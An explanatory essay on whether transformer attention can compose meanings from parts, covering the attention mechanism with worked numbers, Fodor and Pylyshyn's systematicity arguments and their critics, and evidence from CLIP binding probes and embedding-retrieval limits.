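# Compositionality in Transformers: Whether Dot-Product Attention Can Build Wholes from Parts

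## How does a transformer compute, and why is it called a pattern matcher?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, by repeatedly comparing the sequence's pieces and mixing information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design in work on machine translation. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it "the standard architecture" for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

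Compositionality is, roughly, the property that a whole gets its meaning from its parts and how they are combined. It would explain why someone who has never seen the sentence "the violinist photographed the plumber" understands it at once. Critics doubt that transformers work this way. Their core operation, dot-product attention, compares lists of numbers by a sum of products and then takes a weighted average, which looks to critics like matching patterns without applying a rule to parts. Defenders answer that attention can combine parts into wholes when a model has many layers and is trained on enough text, or that people don't combine parts as strictly as the critics suppose.

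### From text to vectors

Text reaches a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. These parts don't always match the units of grammar or arithmetic. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, whose tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 takes 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which helps to explain why such models struggled with long arithmetic.

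Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model looks up in a table. GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens, and each embedding has 12,288 numbers. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. The table has one entry for "bank", whether the text is about rivers or money, so the model has to use the surrounding words to tell the two senses apart.

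The model measures how well two vectors match by taking their dot product, which means multiplying their corresponding coordinates and adding the results. For (2, 1) and (1, 3), that gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

### Attention

Attention heads compare tokens. Each head contains several matrices, which are grids of numbers, set by training, that turn one vector into another. One matrix turns the vector at each position into a query, a second into a key, and a third into a value. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of every position it can use, and the results determine how much of each position's value it copies. In "the cup fell because it was wet", a head could copy information about "cup" to the position of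 "it".

Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line, where Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of coordinates in a key:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

QKᵀ is the table of dot products between every query and every key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

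For example, suppose a position has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and the head can draw on only two positions, A and B. Keys have four coordinates, so the head divides every dot product by √4 = 2.

| Position | Key | Dot product with query | Scaled score | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | (10, 0) |
| B | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | (0, 10) |

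The output is 0.88 × (10, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 10), or about (8.8, 1.2), which is mostly A's value with a little of B's. If the query is multiplied by four, the scaled scores become 8 and 0, the weights become 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the head copies A's value almost exactly. Both outputs are weighted averages, but critics' description of attention as a kind of blurring fits the first better than the second.

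Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores at a manageable size. If the coordinates of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ. The heads in the original transformer used 64 coordinates, so without the division, scores would typically be about 8 above or below zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax to its extremes, where small adjustments to the weights barely change the output and training gets almost no signal.

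In a language model, a head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, because later tokens don't exist yet when the model is writing. The formula also doesn't depend on word order, so if the earlier words are shuffled, the head returns the same average of their embeddings. Designers therefore add information about position separately. The original transformer added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each embedding.

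A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The original model had eight heads per layer, and GPT-3 has 96. Each head produces only one set of weights for each position, so a layer needs several heads to bring in different information from different places.

### Layers, depth and the next token

After attention, each layer applies a feed-forward network to each position separately. Each neuron in the network takes the dot product of the position's vector with its own input weights, passes the result through a non-linear function (in the original design, one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies an output vector by the result. The non-linear step matters because two averages in a row, with fixed weights, amount to a single average. With enough neurons, a network of this kind can approximate any reasonably smooth function.

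Attention and the feed-forward network both add their results to the vector at each position rather than replacing it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, a walk-through by an engineer who worked on reverse-engineering such models, treats it as a data structure with two operations, taking a dot product with it and adding to it. Only attention moves information between positions.

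The stream also lets a later layer use what an earlier one left there. *Talking Heads* (2024) documents a case in OpenAI's GPT-2, where three dimensions of the model's internal activity encode the positions of items in a list. Depth, the number of layers, matters so much to the argument over compositionality because the second layer compares vectors that already carry information from their context, and the third compares the results of the second.

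After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final position's vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the program uses them to pick a token. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers for a hard question as for an easy one. In the standard design, a model can do more computation only by producing more tokens, as it does when it writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer.

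The numbers in the matrices and embeddings start out random. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's prediction for the next token in a stretch of text with the actual token, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually follow this with further training, for example on people's rankings of different answers. They don't write in rules of grammar or arithmetic at any stage.

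### The charge

Take away the vocabulary of queries and keys, and attention turns out to be an old statistical tool. Shalizi (2023), in *“Attention”, “Transformers”, in Neural Network “Large Language Models”*, identifies it as kernel smoothing, which E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson proposed independently in 1964. To guess the value of a function at a new point, kernel smoothing averages the values at known points and gives more weight to the points that resemble the new one. The query is the new point, and the keys and values are the known data. Human attention is selective, Shalizi complains, while this procedure gives every available vector some weight and is "just about similarity". (He also thinks it remarkable how much engineers have achieved with it.)

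François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC reasoning tests, extends this idea to the whole model. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he describes attention as recombining tokens in a way that favours those already close to each other, layer after layer, until the model has a smooth space in which the point between two meanings is an intermediate meaning. He compares the result to a database that can return points between its entries. It stores facts and millions of small programs, such as one for rewriting a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Given a prompt, he writes, the model is "merely going to fetch the program that your prompt points to". He allows that interpolation can produce real generalisation as well as nonsense, and he offers the database as one mental model among several. In *Faith and Fate*, an essay on multiplication experiments by Dziri and colleagues,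 Gallagher (2024) similarly compares models to search engines that recall rough matches for parts of a problem and stitch them together.

Critics argue that if a transformer only scores similarity and averages, it retrieves and blends material from its training rather than applying rules to parts. The difference shows up in unfamiliar cases. A pocket calculator that can add 3 + 5 can also add 5 + 3, because its procedure doesn't depend on which numbers it is given. A system that works by resemblance should do well near its training examples and worse further away, even where the same rule applies.

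There is evidence of this pattern in tests of GPT-4 reported by Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. When it had to decode a simple cipher, it succeeded on 51% of messages that decoded to likely sentences and 13% of those that decoded to unlikely strings of words. A rule for counting or decoding does not depend on how common the answer is. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have followed it, so the exact figures are out of date. The test is still useful because it checks whether resemblance to common text affects the answers in a task where only the rule should matter.

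### Does the mechanism settle it?

The word "only" makes the charge too strong. Attention does not have to favour tokens that resemble each other, because queries and keys come from different matrices, which training can set to almost any values. Suppose that two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), that the query matrix changes nothing, and that the key matrix swaps the two coordinates. The first token then scores 0 against a copy of itself and 1 against the other token, whose embedding has nothing in common with its own. A head measures the fit between a query and a key, and that fit can represent "is the subject of this verb" as easily as "means something similar". Chollet's description is accurate for the simplest form of attention but too narrow for the form that models use. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which are not averages.

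Millière and Buckner object more generally to arguments that a model cannot have some capacity because its workings are merely linear algebra, statistics, or next-token prediction. They call this the "Redescription Fallacy." By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is just hammers hitting strings, and a brain could not think because it is just firing neurons. Such arguments need a further premise, that a system built from these operations cannot implement the capacity.

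Ku and colleagues make this point using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for describing any system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's example of a cash register, the theory of addition explains why the order of the items doesn't affect the bill, and one can understand this without opening the machine. Saying that a transformer "only multiplies matrices" describes its implementation, while the dispute about rules and parts is mostly about its algorithm.

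This reply is a good answer to the crude version of the charge, but it doesn't refute Chollet, who claims that the algorithm the layers carry out together is interpolation. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, warns that Marr's scheme is a "leaky abstraction" when researchers apply it to language models, because they have to justify where they draw the line between levels. The reply also doesn't show that a transformer applies rules, only that the matrices don't settle whether it does.

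Good behaviour alone can't settle the question either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up replies that a huge team of programmers stored in advance. It would talk exactly like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner suggest taking as the default hypothesis that a language model is a Blockhead, then checking whether the evidence, including evidence from inside the network, refutes it.

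Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) instead accept the label in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*. They replaced most content words in a passage with random nonsense, kept the word order, function words and endings such as "-ed", and asked language models to translate the result into English. One test used a sports article published that day, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have trained on it. From "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" the model recovered "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards". It got both football teams wrong and gave "steady growth" where the original had "relative mediocrity".

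Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose these examples, so they can't show how often the model succeeds. They do count against the idea that pattern matching means finding a stored text with similar words, since there were hardly any words left to match. The model must have used a pattern with open slots, something like "he had (number) of these for (number) of those". A critic can reply that filling slots with whatever is most plausible is still not following a rule. Much of the disagreement about "pattern matching" is about how abstract a pattern can get before it counts as a rule.

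### Three questions

A 1998 experiment helps to distinguish three things that arguments about transformers often confuse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, described it in an interview with Communications of the ACM. He trained small networks to return whatever binary number they received, using only even numbers for training. The networks succeeded on some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place.

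With enough units, someone could set the weights by hand so that each output digit copies its input digit, and the network would then handle every number of that length. Training on these examples did not lead the networks to those weights. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus argues more generally that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. Whether that holds for transformers has to be tested by experiment, because a proof that suitable weights exist shows what a network can represent but not what it will learn.

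Even if a network behaves correctly, its architecture may not explain why. If Marcus had trained the same networks on odd numbers too and they had then copied everything perfectly, the architecture would not be the reason, since the same architecture fails after different training. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural networks on this ground in 1988, with a dilemma that Millière and Buckner place at the centre of the debate. Either networks fail to reproduce the orderly way in which thought recombines its parts, or they reproduce it by implementing a system of symbols and rules, in which case the symbols and rules are the explanation. A transformer could pass every behavioural test and still face the second half of this dilemma.

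## What does compositionality require of a system?

Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma rests on an older idea from semantics, the study of meaning in language. According to the principle of compositionality, the meanings of an expression's parts and the way they fit together fix the meaning of the whole. As an equation:

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

Here a and b are expressions, m gives the meaning of an expression, F is a grammatical operation that joins two expressions, and G is the corresponding operation on meanings. The equation means that joining two expressions and taking the meaning of the result gives the same answer as taking their meanings and joining those. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism, and Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) describe compositionality this way in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. The rule log(xy)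 = log x + log y has the same form, with multiplication as F and addition as G.

### One sentence, worked through

In "John loves Mary", the names mean the people, and "loves" means a set of pairs with the lover first. If the only love is John's for Mary and Mary's for Bill, that set is {(John, Mary), (Mary, Bill)}. The grammar builds the sentence in two steps, and each step has its own operation on meanings.

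1. Join "loves" and "Mary". The matching operation collects everyone who comes before Mary in a pair, which gives {John}.
2. Join "John" and "loves Mary". The matching operation checks whether John is in that set. He is, so the sentence is true.

For "Mary loves John", nobody comes before John in a pair, so "loves John" means the empty set. Mary isn't in it, and the sentence is false. The new sentence needed no new word meanings and no new operations. (A full theory gives a sentence more than "true" or "false" as its meaning, usually the conditions under which it would be true, but the steps are similar.)

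The equation implies that replacing a part with a synonym doesn't change the meaning of the whole, but some sentences seem to be counterexamples. "'Attorney' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "lawyer" replaces "attorney". Ann may doubt that all attorneys are lawyers without doubting that all lawyers are lawyers. In *Compositionality II*, Pagin and Westerståhl count quotation and belief reports among the principle's problem cases, along with idioms and ambiguity.

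In another way, the equation is a surprisingly weak requirement. Zoltán Szabó notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* that a language in which every expression is its own meaning satisfies the principle trivially. He also imagines Crypto-English, which is English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March" have swapped meanings. It satisfies the principle too, because no two of its sentences have the same structure and synonymous parts but different meanings. So some function G exists, though with a bizarre exception. Yet nobody could work out from its words what "Elephants are grey" means in Crypto-English.

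So a system could satisfy the equation with an enormous table of sentences and their meanings, like Blockhead, the imaginary machine that looks up stored replies. But people usually also want compositionality to explain how a finite mind can handle an endless supply of new sentences. That requires words to keep roughly the same meanings from one sentence to the next, and the rules to be few and general.

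### Constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) made these extra demands part of a theory of the mind. They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking resembles a computer program operating on symbols. Their opponents, the connectionists, modelled the mind with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, the ancestors of today's neural networks.

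The Classical view holds that a complex mental representation has constituents, which are parts that are themselves representations, and that mental processes respond to how those constituents are arranged.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with two toy machines, both of which infer A from "A & B" (A and B are both true). The Classical machine has a tape and one rule, which is to write P whenever an expression of the form P & Q appears on the tape. The rule detaches "A" from "A & B", which contains it as a part, so the same rule also works on "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)". The Connectionist machine has a unit labelled "A & B" whose activity switches on another unit, labelled "A", but neither unit is part of the other. The labels are there for the engineer, and changing them would not affect how the machine runs.

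Spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it constituents. A network might represent a cup by a pattern of features, one of which stands for having a handle. That feature helps define cups, but it isn't part of the thought in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Similarly, a transformer embedding with thousands of coordinates has parts in one sense, but it takes further evidence to show that any of them is a constituent.

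The same pages of the 1988 paper describe the binding problem, which is how to tie each part to its role. A network could represent "John loves Mary" by switching on the features John-as-subject, loves, and Mary-as-object. This distinguishes the sentence from "Mary loves John". But adding "and Bill hates Sally" switches on three more features, and all six fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well, because nothing ties Mary to the loving rather than the hating.

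One could add finer features, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary. But then the network needs about as many features as there are sentences, where one would hope to need about as many as there are words. And John-as-lover-of-Mary has no more connection with Mary-as-lover-of-John than with any other feature. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the only way out was to give the features an internal structure, which would amount to conceding the Classical view. (Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, soon proposed a different way out, which multiplies vectors for parts by vectors for roles.)

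### Three facts about minds

Why should anyone think that minds need constituents? The 1988 paper appeals mainly to productivity, systematicity and inferential coherence.

Productivity is the ability to form and understand an unlimited number of new expressions. A child who understands "the malt that lay in the house that Jack built" can follow the rhyme as it adds a rat, a cat and a dog. A finite brain can't store an unlimited list, so it must build long expressions out of shorter ones. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland replied that people are poor at this, citing the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such sentences overload memory, and that people do better with more time or pencil and paper, which shows that their knowledge goes further than their performance.

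They also thought productivity was a special problem for networks. Giving a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) more tape doesn't change its program, but adding memory units to a 1980s network makes it a different network. This part of the argument fits transformers less well, because a transformer applies the same matrices at every position, so it can read and write longer texts, within limits, without any change to its weights.

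Productivity depends on an idealisation, since nobody understands more than a finite number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, the property that a mind able to think one thought can also think its recombinations. They contrast knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist might learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then thought is systematic too.

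They expected the same of animals. They thought it would be odd if a creature could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They admitted that this was an empirical matter, but were "prepared to bet" on it.

Inferential coherence means that someone who can make one inference can also make others of the same logical form. For example, someone who can conclude "John went to the store" from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store" can also conclude it from "John and Mary went to the store". On the Classical view, both inferences use the same operation, detaching a constituent. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that a network could have a connection for one inference and lack one for the other.

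### The dilemma

With these facts in place the argument runs as follows.

1. Abilities to think come in clusters. Whoever can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. A theory of the mind should explain why this is so, and not merely allow it.
3. If the two thoughts have the same constituents, and the same operation puts them together, then having the means to think one gives a person the means to think the other.
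4. If the two thoughts are separate units in a network, nothing about networks as such makes the second come with the first. Whether a network that handles "John loves Mary" also handles "Mary loves John" depends on its wiring and its training.
5. So a network that explains the clusters must do so by having constituents and operations sensitive to them.

The conclusion does not imply that networks can't think. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that one can build a Turing machine out of a network and run any symbolic program on it. According to *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009), connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so offers no alternative to one. In the second case, the network would belong to the physical level of David Marr's three levels, and the symbols would provide the explanation at the level of the algorithm.

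The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. The brain is a neural network, so if no network could be systematic, human thought couldn't be either. This is a fair reply to a careless version of the argument. But Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for networks that implement symbols, and they assumed that the brain is one of them. They claimed that being a network doesn't explain why the brain is systematic.

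### Do symbols guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raised a more damaging objection to step 3. According to Phillips's (2007) review of his book *The Systematicity Arguments*, neither side can explain systematicity.

Phillips describes a small grammar that shows why. A sentence has the form "Subject loves Object", and Subject and Object can each be "John" or "Mary". The grammar therefore produces both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and can't produce one without the other. If Subject can only be "John" and Object can only be "Mary", the grammar still has constituents and its rules still work on structure, but it produces "John loves Mary" and never "Mary loves John".

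To explain systematicity, the Classical theorist also has to assume that the same class of words fills both slots. This extra assumption seems natural, but connectionists can add one too. They can assume that brains happen to contain only networks that treat the two sentences alike.

Aizawa's standard for judging such additions comes from the history of astronomy. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could fit this by having each planet travel on a small circle that moved along a larger one, but he had no independent reason for the extra circles. In Copernicus's system, the backward motion follows from the Earth and the planets all going round the Sun. Aizawa concludes that connectionist and Classical accounts of systematicity both need additions that, like Ptolemy's extra circles, have no independent justification.

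Fodor and McLaughlin required that systematicity follow from a theory as a matter of natural law. Robert Hadley, who had built a connectionist model of sentence comprehension, thought this standard was too high. His *Explaining Systematicity* (1997) argued that many accepted scientific explanations could not meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism says that Classical theories can't meet it either. Saving Fodor and McLaughlin's argument against connectionism would take a weaker standard that Classical theories meet and connectionist ones don't, and the entry concludes that nobody has made a convincing case for one.

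The Classical account does keep one advantage, which Aizawa (2020) brings out in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* by separating two facts. The first is that the abilities to think that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John depend on each other. The second is that the two thoughts are related in meaning, since they concern the same people and the same relation. These facts needn't go together, because one can imagine a mind in which the abilities to think that John loves Mary and that the cat is on the mat depend on each other, though these thoughts are unrelated in meaning.

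If thoughts have constituents, someone who loses the concept of Mary loses both thoughts about her. If the four thoughts were unrelated symbols, say ♦, ♥, ♣ and ♠, losing one would not affect the others. So constituents explain much of why the facts go together, though a strange enough grammar could break the pattern.

Finding constituents inside a transformer would therefore not be enough to show that it is compositional. One would also want to know whether the model can use the same constituent in every role. If the architecture permits unsystematic behaviour, that would not show that transformers lack compositionality, since symbolic programs permit such behaviour too.

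### How systematic are people?

The premise that human thought is systematic has critics of its own. Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that careful definitions of systematicity turn out either trivial or false. Part of the trouble is that the letters in "whoever can think aRb can think bRa" seem to allow any individuals and any relation. Most people have no difficulty with "the hiker climbed the mountain", and it is less clear what thought they have when they read "the mountain climbed the hiker". (A defender can say that they understand it perfectly well, which is how they know that it is absurd.)

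Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that it is uncertain exactly how systematic languages are, and Fodor had already written in 1987 that even a little systematicity would make trouble for his rivals. Aizawa reads the challenge modestly, as a demand to explain why thought is as systematic as it is. That seems the right reading, and it also makes the comparison with machines fairer, because a model with gaps in the same places as people's would be no worse as a theory of people.

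Idioms also strain the principle of compositionality. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much with "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. Fodor and Pylyshyn treat this as an exception that supports the rule, because the idiom isn't systematic either. "The man kicked over the bucket" has nothing to do with death. One can also treat a fixed phrase as a single part, since the principle leaves open what the parts are, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* explains with the phrase "a lot of". This saves the principle, but one should be suspicious of any defence that keeps enlarging the parts until they are whole sentences.

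Context is harder to deal with, and it matters more for transformers, whose layers keep adjusting each word's vector to suit its neighbours. Cutting grass is a different activity from cutting a cake. The equation can still hold, as long as the meaning "cut" has in each context combines with the other meanings to fix the meaning of the phrase. Fodor and Pylyshyn's account has the stronger requirement that a word make approximately the same contribution everywhere, because otherwise sharing the word would not explain why the sentences are related.

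Smolensky denied that a word has the same meaning in every context. He argued that the representation of "coffee" derived from a can with coffee differs from the one derived from a man with coffee, and that the various meanings have only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises, not merely something similar.

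Whatever an inference relies on has to stay constant through the inference, but a representation could vary with context in other respects. Researchers have to examine a transformer's vectors to find out whether they meet this requirement.

### Behaviour, representation and explanation

"Systematic" can describe a system's behaviour or its internal representations. Vegner and colleagues call these behavioural and representational systematicity, and complain that researchers often test behaviour while citing Fodor and Pylyshyn, who were arguing about representations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point. Someone who understands "the kitten sleeps", and knows how kittens and puppies are related, will understand "the puppy sleeps". Compositionality could explain this, but the observation alone doesn't entail compositionality.

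A system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to detect. In one experiment, an animal sees a pair of matching items and has to choose another matching pair over a pair that doesn't match. Psychologists took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different". Mike Young and colleagues then found that certain animals solved the task by responding to the amount of variety in a set of items, without comparing relations.

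A system can also fail a behavioural test despite having the right representations. A child who doesn't look for a hidden toy may know it is still there but have lost interest. Similarly, Vegner and colleagues suggest that one component of a large neural network may hold well-structured representations that another component spoils before they reach the output. They conclude that researchers must examine a network's internal representations as well as test its behaviour. Showing that a network behaves systematically on a sound test without having systematic internal representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge outright.

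Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge asked for an explanation of why minds are systematic, so a network with the right representations would meet only part of it. They accepted that a connectionist could build only networks that have a unit for "aRb" whenever they have one for "bRa", but said one must then explain how nature "contrives to produce only systematic minds". Fodor and McLaughlin added in 1990 that an engineer could just as easily wire a network to represent "aRb" if and only if it represents some unrelated "zSq". A single systematic network therefore shows only that such networks are possible, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had never denied. This is one reason the debate continued after 2023, when Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered the challenge with a transformer trained on many small languages.

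Could learning be the missing mechanism? Children hear "Mary" before verbs and after them all the time, so perhaps their experience does the work that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave to the architecture. To judge that, one has to know how much of the answer was in the experience already. Hadley proposed three grades of systematicity in 1994 for this purpose, which Vegner and colleagues apply to current tests:

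- Weak systematicity is success with new combinations of words, when each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position in training. A system might learn from "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", and then have to process "Mary loves John".
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with other sentences embedded in them, provided that training has shown the words in the positions they occupy there.
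- Strong systematicity is success with words in positions where they never appeared in training. A system that had met "Mary" only as an object would have to cope with "Mary" as a subject.

The grades differ in how fully the training data cover the positions and pairings in which the test uses each part. When coverage is high, a system that works by resemblance could do well, since every word in the test sentence has appeared in the same position before. In a test of strong systematicity, the sentences resemble the training data much less. Vegner and colleagues point out that strong systematicity is also hard to test for in the largest language models, because researchers outside the companies that build them usually can't see the training text.

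### A checklist

The arguments give five requirements that one can check separately. Reusable parts, binding and structure-sensitive operations concern a system's internal workings. Success on new combinations and success at greater length and depth can be observed in its behaviour.

| Requirement | What the system has to do | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable parts | Use the same representation of Mary wherever Mary comes up, apart from adjustments to context | Unrelated representations for Mary who loves and Mary who is loved |
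| Binding | Tie each part to its role | One representation for both "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" |
| Operations sensitive to structure | Apply the same procedure to everything of the same form | Inferring P from "P & Q" for some contents and not for others |
| Success on new combinations | Handle known parts in pairings or positions that were missing from training | Misreading "Mary loves John" after meeting "Mary" only as an object |
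| Success at greater length and depth | Handle expressions that are longer or more deeply nested than those in training | Drawing a conclusion from three joined facts but not from four |

People would not get full marks on tests of length and depth, as the sentence about the man, the boy and the girl shows. They tend to make fewer mistakes when they have more time or something to write on, so a fair test should record whether a machine improves under the same conditions.

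## Can similarity between vectors represent structure?

The simplest way to turn a sentence into one vector is to add up its word vectors, but the sum doesn't preserve which word fills which role. If John is (1, 0) and Mary is (0, 1), their sum is (1, 1) whichever of them is the subject.

- "John loves Mary": (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)
- "Mary loves John": (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

If a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same vector, because both sums add the same three word vectors. Any query therefore has the same dot product with both sentences, so no encoding of a question can get "John" from one and "Mary" from the other.

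The sum still loses word order if we add information about position, as transformer designers do. If p₁ and p₃ are the vectors for the first and third positions, the totals are John + p₁ + Mary + p₃ and Mary + p₁ + John + p₃, which are equal. The sum shows that John was present and that something came first, but not that John came first.

Adding vectors is a good way to represent a set of things but a poor way to represent the relations between them. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates this with a duck and a capybara. The sum of their vectors describes a scene containing both animals well, but it is the same whichever one is perched on the other.

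### Pictures and captions

Real systems that compress a whole input into one vector do more than add up words, but they can fail in a similar way. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to turn an image into a vector and another to do the same for a caption. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together, so that a dot product can pick the right caption for a picture. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) found that such models often treat a caption as an unordered collection of words.

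Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed this and then looked for the cause. For each image of two objects, they had CLIP choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "orange square and blue triangle" and "blue square and orange triangle". CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time on simple coloured shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of animal images. Guessing would give 50%.

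The binding might be missing from the vectors, or the comparison might fail to detect it. To find out, Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a vector, to name the colour of a given object. They tested the probes on pairings of colour and object left out of the probes' training. On the coloured shapes, the probes were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from caption vectors, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours.

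Random guessing is too low a baseline, because a vector that only lists the colours present already narrows the choice. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore also trained encoders to recognise attributes without tying them to objects. Probes on those encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions. Probes on CLIP scored higher, so its vectors hold more than a list, though the evidence is stronger for images. The researchers then trained a single matrix on captions with swapped attributes, and applying it to CLIP's caption vectors improved its matching on several benchmarks.

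So CLIP's encoders do bind, but they store the binding in ways that don't align between images and text. Training probably gave them little reason to align it, since a list of a picture's contents is usually enough to tell its caption from the captions of unrelated pictures.

A comparison between two texts can also miss a small change that reverses the meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1. A sentence saying that funding "may be available" scored 0.96 against a version saying that it "may very well be available". Negating one of the two raised the score to 0.98. One example can't show how common this is.

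### How many sets can one vector pick out?

Search systems often rely on single vectors too. An embedding model turns each document into a vector in advance, turns each incoming query into a vector, and returns the documents with the largest dot products. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines which sets of documents such a system can return at all.

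The limit is easy to see in one dimension, where each vector is a single number. Suppose documents 1, 2 and 3 have the vectors 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3, so the top two can be 2 and 3, or 1 and 2, but never 1 and 3.

In general, a retrieval task can be written as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which query and document vectors can be chosen so that every dot product has the same sign as its table entry. Weller and colleagues prove that ranking every relevant document above every irrelevant one takes at least the sign rank minus one dimensions, and that the sign rank itself is always enough. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any embedding size there are tasks that no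 model with embeddings of that size can do perfectly, however it is trained.

One experiment left out language altogether. Each document and query had its own vector, with one query for each possible pair of documents, and gradient descent fitted the vectors directly to the correct answers. For each number of dimensions, documents were added until the method could no longer get every pair right. The breaking points followed a cubic curve, which extrapolates to about 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096. A real model should do worse, since it has to compute its vectors from text and can't see the answers.

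They then built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles listing things that a person likes, with queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two profiles answer each query, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly all the pairs that one can form from 46 of the profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the relevant profiles into their top 100. With only the 46 profiles to search, the best model still put fewer than 60% of the relevant ones in its top two. BM25, an old method that counts matching words, came close to a perfect score. (When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in the small version, BM25 lost nearly 90% of its score and fell behind most of the embedding models.)

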